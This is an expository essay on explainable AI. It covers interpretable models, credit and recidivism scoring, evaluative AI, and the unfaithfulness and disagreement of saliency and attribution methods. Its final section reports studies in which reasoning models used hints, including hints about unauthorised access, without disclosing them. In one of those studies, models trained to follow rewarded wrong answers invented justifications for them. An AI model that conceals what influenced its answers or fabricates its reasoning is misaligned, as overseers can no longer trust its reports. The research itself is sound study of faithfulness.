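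Rudin's opening argument doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, such as "Had you owed £7,000, the bank would have approved the loan." This statement doesn't imitate the whole model, and the bank can check it exactly by running the model once. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on practical grounds, because the bank has to choose among several without knowing which change would be easiest for the applicant. That is a good reason to doubt that counterfactuals are enough, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

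### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's conclusion would be harder to accept if interpretable models were much less accurate. She calls it a myth that they must be less accurate, and cites DARPA's chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as an example of blind belief in that myth. Her claim is mainly about tabular data, meaning spreadsheet data with meaningful columns such as income, age or number of arrests. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on such data once it has been properly prepared.

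One of her examples is a competitor to COMPAS that a program called CORELS learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these rules applies:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the paper that introduced CORELS, compared COMPAS with rule lists that predict no arrest when none of their rules applies. Across ten test sets, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. The researchers had to convert COMPAS's ten-point scale into a yes or no, which discarded some of its information.

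COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With a model that needs only three, about 3% of the forms will contain a mistake, and the defendant could spot it herself. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin believes that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it.

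However, both tools are wrong about a third of the time. The rule list shows that a court gains little accuracy from COMPAS, but being able to read its three rules doesn't justify using them to decide someone's freedom. The paper also found that both tools had much higher rates of false positives, or predicted arrests that did not happen, for black people than for white people. An interpretable model doesn't remove this difference, though it makes the source easier to debate.

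### A competition to explain a black box

Rudin's other main example is a 2018 competition to explain a model of credit risk, held by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores. Rudin writes that the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Her team built an interpretable model instead and won an award for it. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the team wrote that they were not certain they had served FICO's needs as much as its customers'. A lender may prefer a model that its competitors can't copy.

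The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for credit, with 23 facts about each. The model had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The team sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and built a small scorecard for each:

*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + Σ *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ))

Here *f*ₚ gives a number of points for each fact *x*ₚ in group *k*, *b*ₖ is a starting value, and σ is a standard function that turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. A second formula of the same kind combines the ten probabilities into one overall risk. The team also constrained the points so that a fact that should raise the risk can never lower it. A borrower can therefore follow the whole calculation, and a longer record of good payments never raises her estimated risk.

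In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared their model with other models. They tested most of the others twice, once with the original data and once with each variable's values grouped into ranges, as in their own model.

| Model | Accuracy with original data | Accuracy with data in ranges |
|---|---|---|
| The team's interpretable model | n/a | 73.8% |
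| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network with two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The interpretable model's lead over XGBoost and the neural network is too small to mean much, but it was clearly no less accurate than they were. The table also shows that data preparation mattered more than the choice between a simple and a complex model. This fits Rudin's experience predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but being able to read the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data.

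Rudin notes that in other people's work, researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than rival ones. This comparison has the same weakness, because the inventors of the interpretable model ran the tests. Her two examples also concern outcomes that are hard for any model to predict. When much of the outcome depends on things nobody recorded, such as a future divorce or illness, a complex model has less room to outperform a simple one.

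Rudin gives a related reason to expect good simple models elsewhere. Because data is limited, there are usually many models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand. This doesn't prove that such a model exists, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

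She therefore proposes a rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Either rule would give a loan applicant more than the right to an explanation does, because the explanation would be the actual calculation. Both rules depend on testing, since somebody has to measure which model is more accurate.

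### Images and language

Babic and colleagues think interpretable models would lose too much accuracy on scans. Rudin's partial answer is a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with examples from its training. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are not post-hoc. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But the network still learns what counts as a resemblance, so a user can see that it matched two heads without knowing whether the match depended on shape, colour or lighting.

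Nobody has a comparable answer for large language models. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they write that many modern models, including language models, "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them. Rudin, a co-author, wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box, but her experience was with medical and criminal records, energy and finance. Her case for interpretable models in loan and bail decisions survives this concession, but it is no longer a general answer to how people should come to trust AI.

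For a language model, testing is more practical than switching to a simpler model, though it is harder than testing a system with one job. A model that reads mammograms has a fixed task and a right answer to compare with. A chatbot may be asked about drug doses and then about a tenancy dispute, and good answers on one topic are little evidence that it will do well on the other. A hospital could still follow London's advice by testing the model on a single task, such as summarising patients' records, and not letting staff use it for any other task until someone has tested it on that task too.

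## The case for redesigning explanations around people and tasks

Rudin would avoid misleading explanations by replacing the model, and London would test the model thoroughly and do without explanations. Other critics want better explanations. They still hope that explaining AI will help people use it well, but they think researchers designed explanations without finding out what people do with them.

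### Explanations that suited their makers

In *Explainable AI*, a 2017 workshop paper subtitled "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. The subtitle alludes to a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who write it to suit themselves. Similarly, the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will make sense to everyone else.

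Miller and his colleagues checked the workshop's reading list, which researchers in the field had helped to compile. Of the 17 papers about explanation, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Fourteen presented work that needed evaluation, but only four of those used data from studies of people.

Miller and his two colleagues acknowledged that the list of 11 papers was too short to describe the whole field. It included the paper that introduced LIME. They praised that paper's experiments with users, but thought that researchers who couldn't run their own experiments should start from what psychologists already knew.

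### What people mean by "why"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller puts the most stress on the finding that people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else.

His example is a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", the program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It can leave out the eyes and wings, although spiders and beetles differ in those too.

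The answer to the loan applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?", depends on what she is comparing the refusal with. If she means "instead of approving me", the answer may be that her debts are too high. If she is thinking of her sister, who has the same income and got a loan, the answer may be that her sister owes less. If she is thinking of last year, when the bank approved her, the answer may be that it has since raised its pass mark. A SHAP chart compares her score with the average for a reference group, which is probably not the comparison she had in mind.

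Miller also found that people want one or two causes, not a complete list, and that statistics rarely satisfy them without a cause. If the bank told the applicant that 30% of people with her debts fail to repay, she would probably ask why. Finally, explanation is social. A good explainer considers what the listener already believes, and the listener can ask more questions or argue.

These findings are a better starting point than researchers' intuitions, but many of them concern what people ask for and accept, which can differ from what is true. In experiments that Miller and his colleagues cite, people favoured simple explanations more than the explanations' likelihood justified. A designer who followed such preferences too closely could produce explanations that people like but that are wrong.

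Miller saw that the danger grows if the goal is trust. He wrote that persuading people that a decision is correct might then matter more than telling them its true cause. A less likely but more convincing explanation might even be better if it led them to "act in some positive way". The system would then be designed to gain the trust of a user who wants to understand, which is a good reason not to make trust the goal.

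### Evidence for and against each option

By 2023, Miller had concluded in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that better explanations of recommendations would not be enough. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. One, Bluster, tells you what to do and then defends that advice. The other, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster. Even contrastive explanations usually give only reasons why the system's own answer is better than the alternatives.

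Miller prefers systems like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He bases it on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, which a system that only defends its recommendation doesn't help people do.

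Miller illustrates the approach with a doctor examining a mark on a patient's back. There are seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights three that it considers likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). It doesn't say which is the most likely. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it, and the system shows her this:

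| Evidence for basal cell carcinoma | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The mark is on the back | Its shape is asymmetric |
| Its colour fits | It itches |
| It has scarring | Its colour changed recently |
| It sometimes bleeds | |

She can then select melanoma and see whether it better explains the shape and the change of colour. An ordinary system might have recommended basal cell carcinoma and shown only the left-hand column.

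Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, produced such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. In its usual form, the weight of a sign for a diagnosis is

log₂ [ P(sign, given this diagnosis) / P(sign, given any other diagnosis) ]

Suppose that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of other marks. Bleeding then has a weight of log₂ 4, or +2. If 10% of basal cell carcinomas change colour, compared with 40% of other marks, a colour change has a weight of −2. The two signs cancel out if they occur independently. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that uses the same measure to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

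In experiments by Le and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with recommendations, and relied less on the system. They were also slightly more likely to under-rely on it, missing help it could have given them. The results are encouraging for Miller, but the approach doesn't remove the risk of over-reliance. Highlighting three of seven diagnoses is itself a kind of recommendation, and if the right one is among the other four, the doctor may never look at it.

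The approach also takes more effort, and Miller expects many people to dislike it. When he described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster to Prudence. But a doctor near the end of a long shift might choose differently from someone in a lecture hall. People may also like the approach for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a study in which some emergency and intensive care doctors preferred a summary of the evidence to a risk score because the score could challenge their authority. The study did not test whether the summary improved their decisions.

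Miller recommends evaluative AI only where a person is accountable for the decision and has time to explore the options. A loan officer with a difficult application, for example, might benefit from seeing the evidence on both sides. But when a bank automatically refuses thousands of applicants, no person weighs the evidence in each case, and Miller accepts that ordinary recommendations may work best for decisions on that scale.

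### Trusting numbers that nobody understood

An explanation can mislead people even when its designer isn't trying to persuade them. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) use the term *explainability pitfalls* for harmful effects that arise without any intent to manipulate. They contrast pitfalls with dark patterns, which are deliberate tricks in software design, such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription.

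Their main example comes from an experiment that Ehsan, Riedl and others had run earlier. Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a dome and watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. All three robots took the same actions, but one gave reasons in plain English and another only announced what it was doing. The third displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was. Nobody told the participants what the numbers meant.

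The researchers had included the numbers only as a baseline for comparison, but participants placed unwarranted faith in them. People with a background in AI rated this robot the hardest to understand but also considered it more intelligent. They associated mathematics with logical thinking, and many expected to use the numbers later to diagnose faults. The numbers could not have helped them much, because they showed how the moves ranked but not why. People without a background in AI took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

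The participants only watched videos and had nothing at stake, so the experiment shows what they thought of the robots, not whether they would have followed a bad one. Still, they trusted a robot more because of an explanation they did not understand, which doesn't fit the assumption that explanations create trust by creating understanding.

A company that knew of this result could display meaningless numbers on purpose, which would turn the pitfall into a dark pattern. Users would be misled in the same way whether or not the company intended it, but a ban on deception would cover only the intentional cases. An honest company would discover its mistake only by studying how users react because, as Ehsan and Riedl admit, nobody can yet predict which explanations will have such effects.

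Some critics recommend training for designers and users, and explanations that make people stop and think. For example, a system could ask users what would happen if the situation were slightly different, or show them what it can't do. These critics also object that developers try to increase trust without asking whether that trust is warranted.

### What can go wrong with a poor explanation

Martens and colleagues, who include both researchers and practitioners, list seven ways in which poor explanations can do harm. These are their examples:

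| Possible harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | A judge rejects a plea deal because an explanation mentions the defendant's criminal record and unstable employment, although the model predicts a low risk of reoffending. |
| Less use of good systems | A credit officer who can't make sense of 20 SHAP values ignores a model that would improve the bank's lending. |
| Loss of privacy | A hospital technician combines several explanations to identify a colleague and learn about the colleague's genetic risk. |
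| Leaked business secrets | Fraudsters learn from a card company's explanations that they should avoid round amounts. |
| Manipulation | A carmaker blames an accident on the road and doesn't mention its self-driving car's delayed brakes. |
| Unfair decisions | A bank discards any explanation that would reveal that its model uses gender. |
| Wasted resources | A card company explains 100 million ordinary payments a day at a cent each, which costs it $1 million a day. |

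They trace these harms to explanations that are unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. An unstable method might name different inputs as important when the bank runs it twice on the same application. Cherry-picking is harder to detect, because what the bank says can be true, and checking it against the model would then confirm it. The bank might tell a woman that it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but not mention that it would have approved her if she had been a man.

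Some of the harms depend on whose interests count. Martens and colleagues class an explanation as "revealing" if it tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have got her the loan, because this gives away the bank's threshold. But the applicant would probably find the threshold the most useful part of the explanation.

The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often any of this happens. The 2025 preprint called the results of poor explanations "actual harms", but the 2026 journal version calls them "risks" and calls for research on how frequent and severe they are.

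Martens and colleagues conclude that explanations can be vital but are not a "silver bullet", and should suit their purpose, audience and context. They want fieldwork on what people need from explanations, and methods that detect poor ones automatically. They also support proposals to require developers to tell regulators in advance what harm their explanations might do, so that users don't have to discover it themselves.

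They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. That explains why a list of SHAP values is useless to most loan applicants. But they also warn that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with what she already believes. Sometimes she needs an explanation that doesn't fit her mental model, so that she notices the problem.

### Explaining a model in order to find its faults

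Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, reject the idea that explanations must be for users and increase their trust, which they count among five fallacies that hold the field back. They divide explainable AI into two cultures, named after the red and blue teams that attack and defend computer systems in security exercises. BLUE XAI gives patients or bank customers simple explanations so they can accept or challenge a decision. RED XAI gives developers detailed explanations so they can find and correct a model's faults. Biecek and Samek think recent surveys of the field pay too much attention to BLUE XAI.

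A developer looking for faults can use several explanations and doesn't need one that satisfies everybody. Biecek and Samek recommend combining explanations that each show a different side of the model. Their example is a model that estimates what footballers are worth. One chart shows how much a player's age contributed to his price, and another shows how the price would change if he were older or younger. A third shows how important age is overall, and a fourth shows the ages of the players in the data. If the data contained few players over 35, for instance, the developer would know from the fourth chart not to rely on the second for that age group.

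They reply to Rudin that her criticism applies to explanations that justify or disguise a bad model, which they also oppose. They would use RED XAI on every model in high-stakes use, including those Rudin calls interpretable, because even ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse and a simple model can still be biased. This reply answers her worry about false reassurance better than her worry about faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation could lead a developer to look for a fault in the wrong place.

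Miller complains that researchers build explanations for themselves, while Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers demand user studies even for tools that only developers will see. They disagree less than it seems, since both sides want an explanation to help the people it is meant for. But the robot experiment suggests that a background in AI doesn't protect developers from reading too much into numbers, so a tool for developers still needs testing on developers.

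### Trust or usefulness

The reformers disagree about how much of the original link between explanation and trust to keep. Miller still wants users to trust AI to the right degree, but he would achieve this mainly by not giving them recommendations that they might trust too much. Even then, a doctor using his system must decide how far to trust its evidence and its choice of likely diagnoses. Ehsan and Riedl want trust to grow out of healthy scepticism and knowledge of what the system can't do. Biecek and Samek treat trust as only one of several reasons to explain a model, and would judge an explanation by whether it brings a measurable benefit. Davis and colleagues similarly propose measuring usefulness.

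Afroogh and colleagues think further reform might only make the field more confused. They propose that experts verify a system's outputs instead, so that a hospital could rely on the system without anyone explaining it.

They object to post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, but consider tools for finding faults useful. They also cite evidence that supports the reformers. Hoffman reviewed 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021 and found that those that interacted with users and adapted to them did most to help people understand the AI, but were the least common. So the disappointing results so far may reflect the explanations researchers chose to build more than the limits of what explanations can do.

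Making usefulness the goal would also change what the reformers have to prove. A hospital that needs explanations for trust has to provide them whatever they achieve. But if the purpose is to help doctors decide, the reformers have to show that explanations help more than alternatives such as a warning when the system is uncertain or a second doctor's opinion, and in some hospitals they might not.

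## Whether explanations show how the model works

An explanation can be short, clear and well suited to its audience but still be wrong about how the model works. A loan applicant who relies on such an explanation may spend a year paying off a debt that had little to do with her refusal. Even if the bank's model is good, an inaccurate explanation gives nobody a good reason to trust the model.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard, because nobody has the correct explanation of a black box to compare it with. Researchers have mostly looked for indirect signs that an explanation is unfaithful, such as when it stays the same even though the model has changed.

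### Saliency maps of a network that knows nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a neural network has learned. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. They did this layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

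Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. A related method, Guided GradCAM, failed in the same way. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, and so did GradCAM. The result was mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference picture, often a black one, to the real picture. After the researchers had randomised several layers, its map of a bird still looked like the bird, so a viewer could easily miss that it no longer showed which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

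In another test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with those from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. A doctor who sees the outline of a lump light up on a mammogram may therefore be learning only about the picture, not the network.

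*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps for trained networks looked different from its maps for random ones. Its original failure therefore doesn't show that the method is useless on every task. But the researchers could recognise a good map only because they had built the pictures themselves, and a doctor with a real mammogram can't check a map that way. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them.

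### Six explanations of one prediction

A data scientist can run several explanation methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

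Almost all the interviewees said the raw numbers from different methods can't be compared. They cared about whether the methods picked the same top inputs, put them in the same order and agreed on the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measurements and applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets.

One measurement was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. For news articles, where each word is an input, two methods usually agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. The results for pictures depended on what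 counted as an input. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 industry and university researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

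The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how small changes to the applicant's file would affect her score, while SHAP compares her score with the average for a reference group. Her debts might explain most of the gap between her score and the average even if a small change in them would hardly affect her score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many conflicts to choices such as what to compare an input with and which altered files count as nearby. They argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Few loan applicants could use the checklist, though it would help data scientists.

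*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. People would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) came closer to a direct test by using synthetic data. Each case had 20 inputs, but the formula that produced the correct answers used only five or six of them, so Katakam could calculate how much each input should matter. The table shows how three common methods did on two of the tasks.

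| Method | Rank correlation with the true order, simple weighted sums | Rank correlation, inputs that combine | Credit given to irrelevant inputs, simple weighted sums | Credit to irrelevant inputs, inputs that combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 16% | 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 17% | 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 25% | 53% |

On the harder task, all three methods gave about half or more of the credit to inputs that had nothing to do with the answer. But the methods were judged against the formula behind the data, and the neural network may have learned something else. It fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors that Katakam had added, so it probably depended on some irrelevant inputs. A method that gave those inputs credit might have been describing the network accurately.

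Whoever builds a model can also shape the explanations it produces. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to doubt explanations.

### The same attribution for opposite models

These experiments don't rule out that a better method would solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods can't solve it for one common use of attributions.

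Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are both complete and linear, which people usually consider strengths. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

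Suppose a model scores loan applicants on one input, the number of credit cards they have, and that applicants are equally likely to have 0, 1 or 2. Here are two models the bank might be using:

| Credit cards | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An applicant with one card scores 0.6 under either model, against an average of 0.5. Each model has only one input, so the whole difference is attributed to it, +0.1 in both cases. But a second card would raise her score to 0.7 under model A and lower it to 0.2 under model B. She can't tell from the attribution alone which would happen.

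An attribution of zero can also mislead. If the scores for 0, 1 and 2 cards were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, an applicant with one card would get an attribution of zero because her score is average, even though the number of cards alone determines her score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's results. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow in general.

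The full theorem applies to models with any number of inputs, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are. It covers any rule that uses attributions to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Such a rule has one worst-case success rate across models where raising the input raises the score, and another across models where raising it lowers the score. These two rates can't add up to more than 100%, which is the total from tossing a coin, with 50% for each.

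This result is about worst cases, and attributions might be much more reliable for a bank's actual model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which way to change an input, or whether the network was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

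In the example, SHAP correctly reports that the applicant's score is 0.1 above average, but it is a mistake to read that number as advice. For advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler method of running the model again with different inputs. The applicant could learn everything about this model from two more runs, one with 0 cards and one with 2. A model with many inputs has too many combinations to try them all, so someone first has to decide what the applicant needs to know.

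*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about simpler models, proving that attributions to single inputs can't capture some very simple functions when inputs are correlated. But it shows that attributions to groups of inputs can work, so changing the form of the explanation may avoid some of these limits.

### What the reader has to know already

Günther and colleagues, whose theorems first appeared in 2025, ask more generally what someone can learn about a model's other decisions from an explanation of one decision. They start with everything a person already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every tree that would have scored her differently, and an explanation lets her also rule out trees that would have led to a different explanation.

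They call the explanation informative if ruling out those extra models narrows down how the model might treat a random sample of other people. If any pattern of scores for those people is still possible, it is uninformative. They found that the answer depends on what the reader knows beforehand:

| Type of explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
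| Gradient | any smooth function | the gradient is limited in size and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor, a rule that usually guarantees the same decision | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | any smooth function, or a decision tree of any depth | the score can't change too quickly, the tree's depth is limited, or no smaller change would have reversed the decision |

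A tree's depth is the largest number of questions that must be answered to reach a result. Without a limit on depth, the tree could have a branch for the applicant alone and treat everyone else in any way.

The extra knowledge matters because it lets people use a counterfactual to learn about cases other than the one it mentions. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that it would have approved her with debts of £7,000. If that is all she knows about the model, it might still refuse people who owe £6,999 or £7,001. But if the bank adds that the score never changes by more than 0.01 for each £100 of debt, she knows that with debts of £7,200 her score would be at most 0.02 below the pass mark.

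A counterfactual that is "uninformative" in this technical sense can still help. An applicant who can get her debts to exactly £7,000 has learned how to get the loan, as long as nothing else changes. The theorem implies only that she has learned nothing about how the model treats a random sample of other cases.

"Informative" is a weak term too. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out even a few patterns of scores, so the right-hand column of the table doesn't show that an explanation will be useful. A limit on depth could also be too high to matter much in practice. The negative results are more striking because the standard for being informative is so weak.

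One of these results concerns additive models, such as the one that Caruana and colleagues used to predict deaths from pneumonia. For such a model, SHAP recovers exactly how much each input contributed to one patient's risk. Günther and colleagues prove that these contributions are still uninformative if the curves behind them could have any shape, because a single point on a curve doesn't reveal the rest of it. Doctors who could see the whole curves spotted the odd pattern for asthma, but a list of SHAP values for one patient would have left out most of what they saw.

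Günther and colleagues conclude that useful explanations for every case are possible only if the model is already simple, which they prove for tabular data under their definition. That is close to Rudin's argument for using interpretable models. But they also suggest keeping the complex model and publishing facts about how stable it is with each explanation, a compromise she doesn't make. They think the problem matters less for a developer looking for bugs than for someone who expects a reliable account of a decision about them.

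### The same decision for different reasons

Even a faithful explanation describes only one model. Many models can be equally accurate, so a bank might have chosen another that would have made the same decision but produced a different explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens.

The study compared the SHAP values of models that gave the same answers, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, which the study counted as substantial disagreement. SHAP values usually agreed closely between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas. In one example, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk. Previous convictions get 38% of the credit in the tree-based model, more than any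 other factor, while age gets 42% in the linear model.

The difference comes from inputs whose effects depend on each other. Suppose experience raises people's pay more if they are well educated. A tree-based model can learn this combination, and SHAP then divides the credit for it between the two inputs. A linear formula can't represent it, so it spreads the effect over education, experience and anything correlated with them. Thackshanaramana proves that more data won't close the gap between the two types of model unless every input has its own separate effect, because then both can learn the same thing.

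The models in these comparisons only had to agree on the final yes or no. One might have given a very high probability that the defendant was high-risk while the other gave one barely high enough for that label, so some difference in the reasons for their predictions is to be expected. The 0.5 cut-off is also a choice, and a different one would change the headline figure.

Despite this result, each explanation might describe its own model correctly. But "age was the main factor" is a fact about the software the court bought, not about the defendant's case. Another accurate system might have judged her for a different reason.

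### When a model states its own reasons

A language model can describe its own reasoning, and some people hope this will avoid the problems of explanation methods applied from outside the model. Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps produce the answer, anyone who reads English can check them.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested whether a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1's did 39% of the time.

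Some hints were more troubling because they told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. For the group that included these hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

Anthropic then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that it would depend more on its written reasoning. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead.

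Both models are now several generations old, and later tests have given more varied results. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated this kind of test on 12 models whose weights are public. They acknowledged a hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training affected this rate more than its size did. The kind of hint also mattered. The models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, but a hint based on their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

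Using a simpler keyword count, Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers that users read. A user who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that appears in the chain of thought.

These percentages depend on how the cases are scored. In a related paper, Young (2026) had three automatic classifiers score the same 10,276 cases. Their overall faithfulness rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, and for some hints they hardly agreed on which cases were faithful. The difference between 25% in one study and 40% in another may therefore mostly reflect how the cases were scored.

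*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into R1's written reasoning, so the researchers knew when that reasoning had changed the answer. The most extreme insertions reduced how often R1 gave its expected answer from 99.7% to 26.4%. Yet R1 disclosed the inserted reason in only 5.1% of cases, or 35.3% when the reason was plausible. A chain of thought can thus affect the answer even though the model's later account leaves it out.

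### Leaving something out

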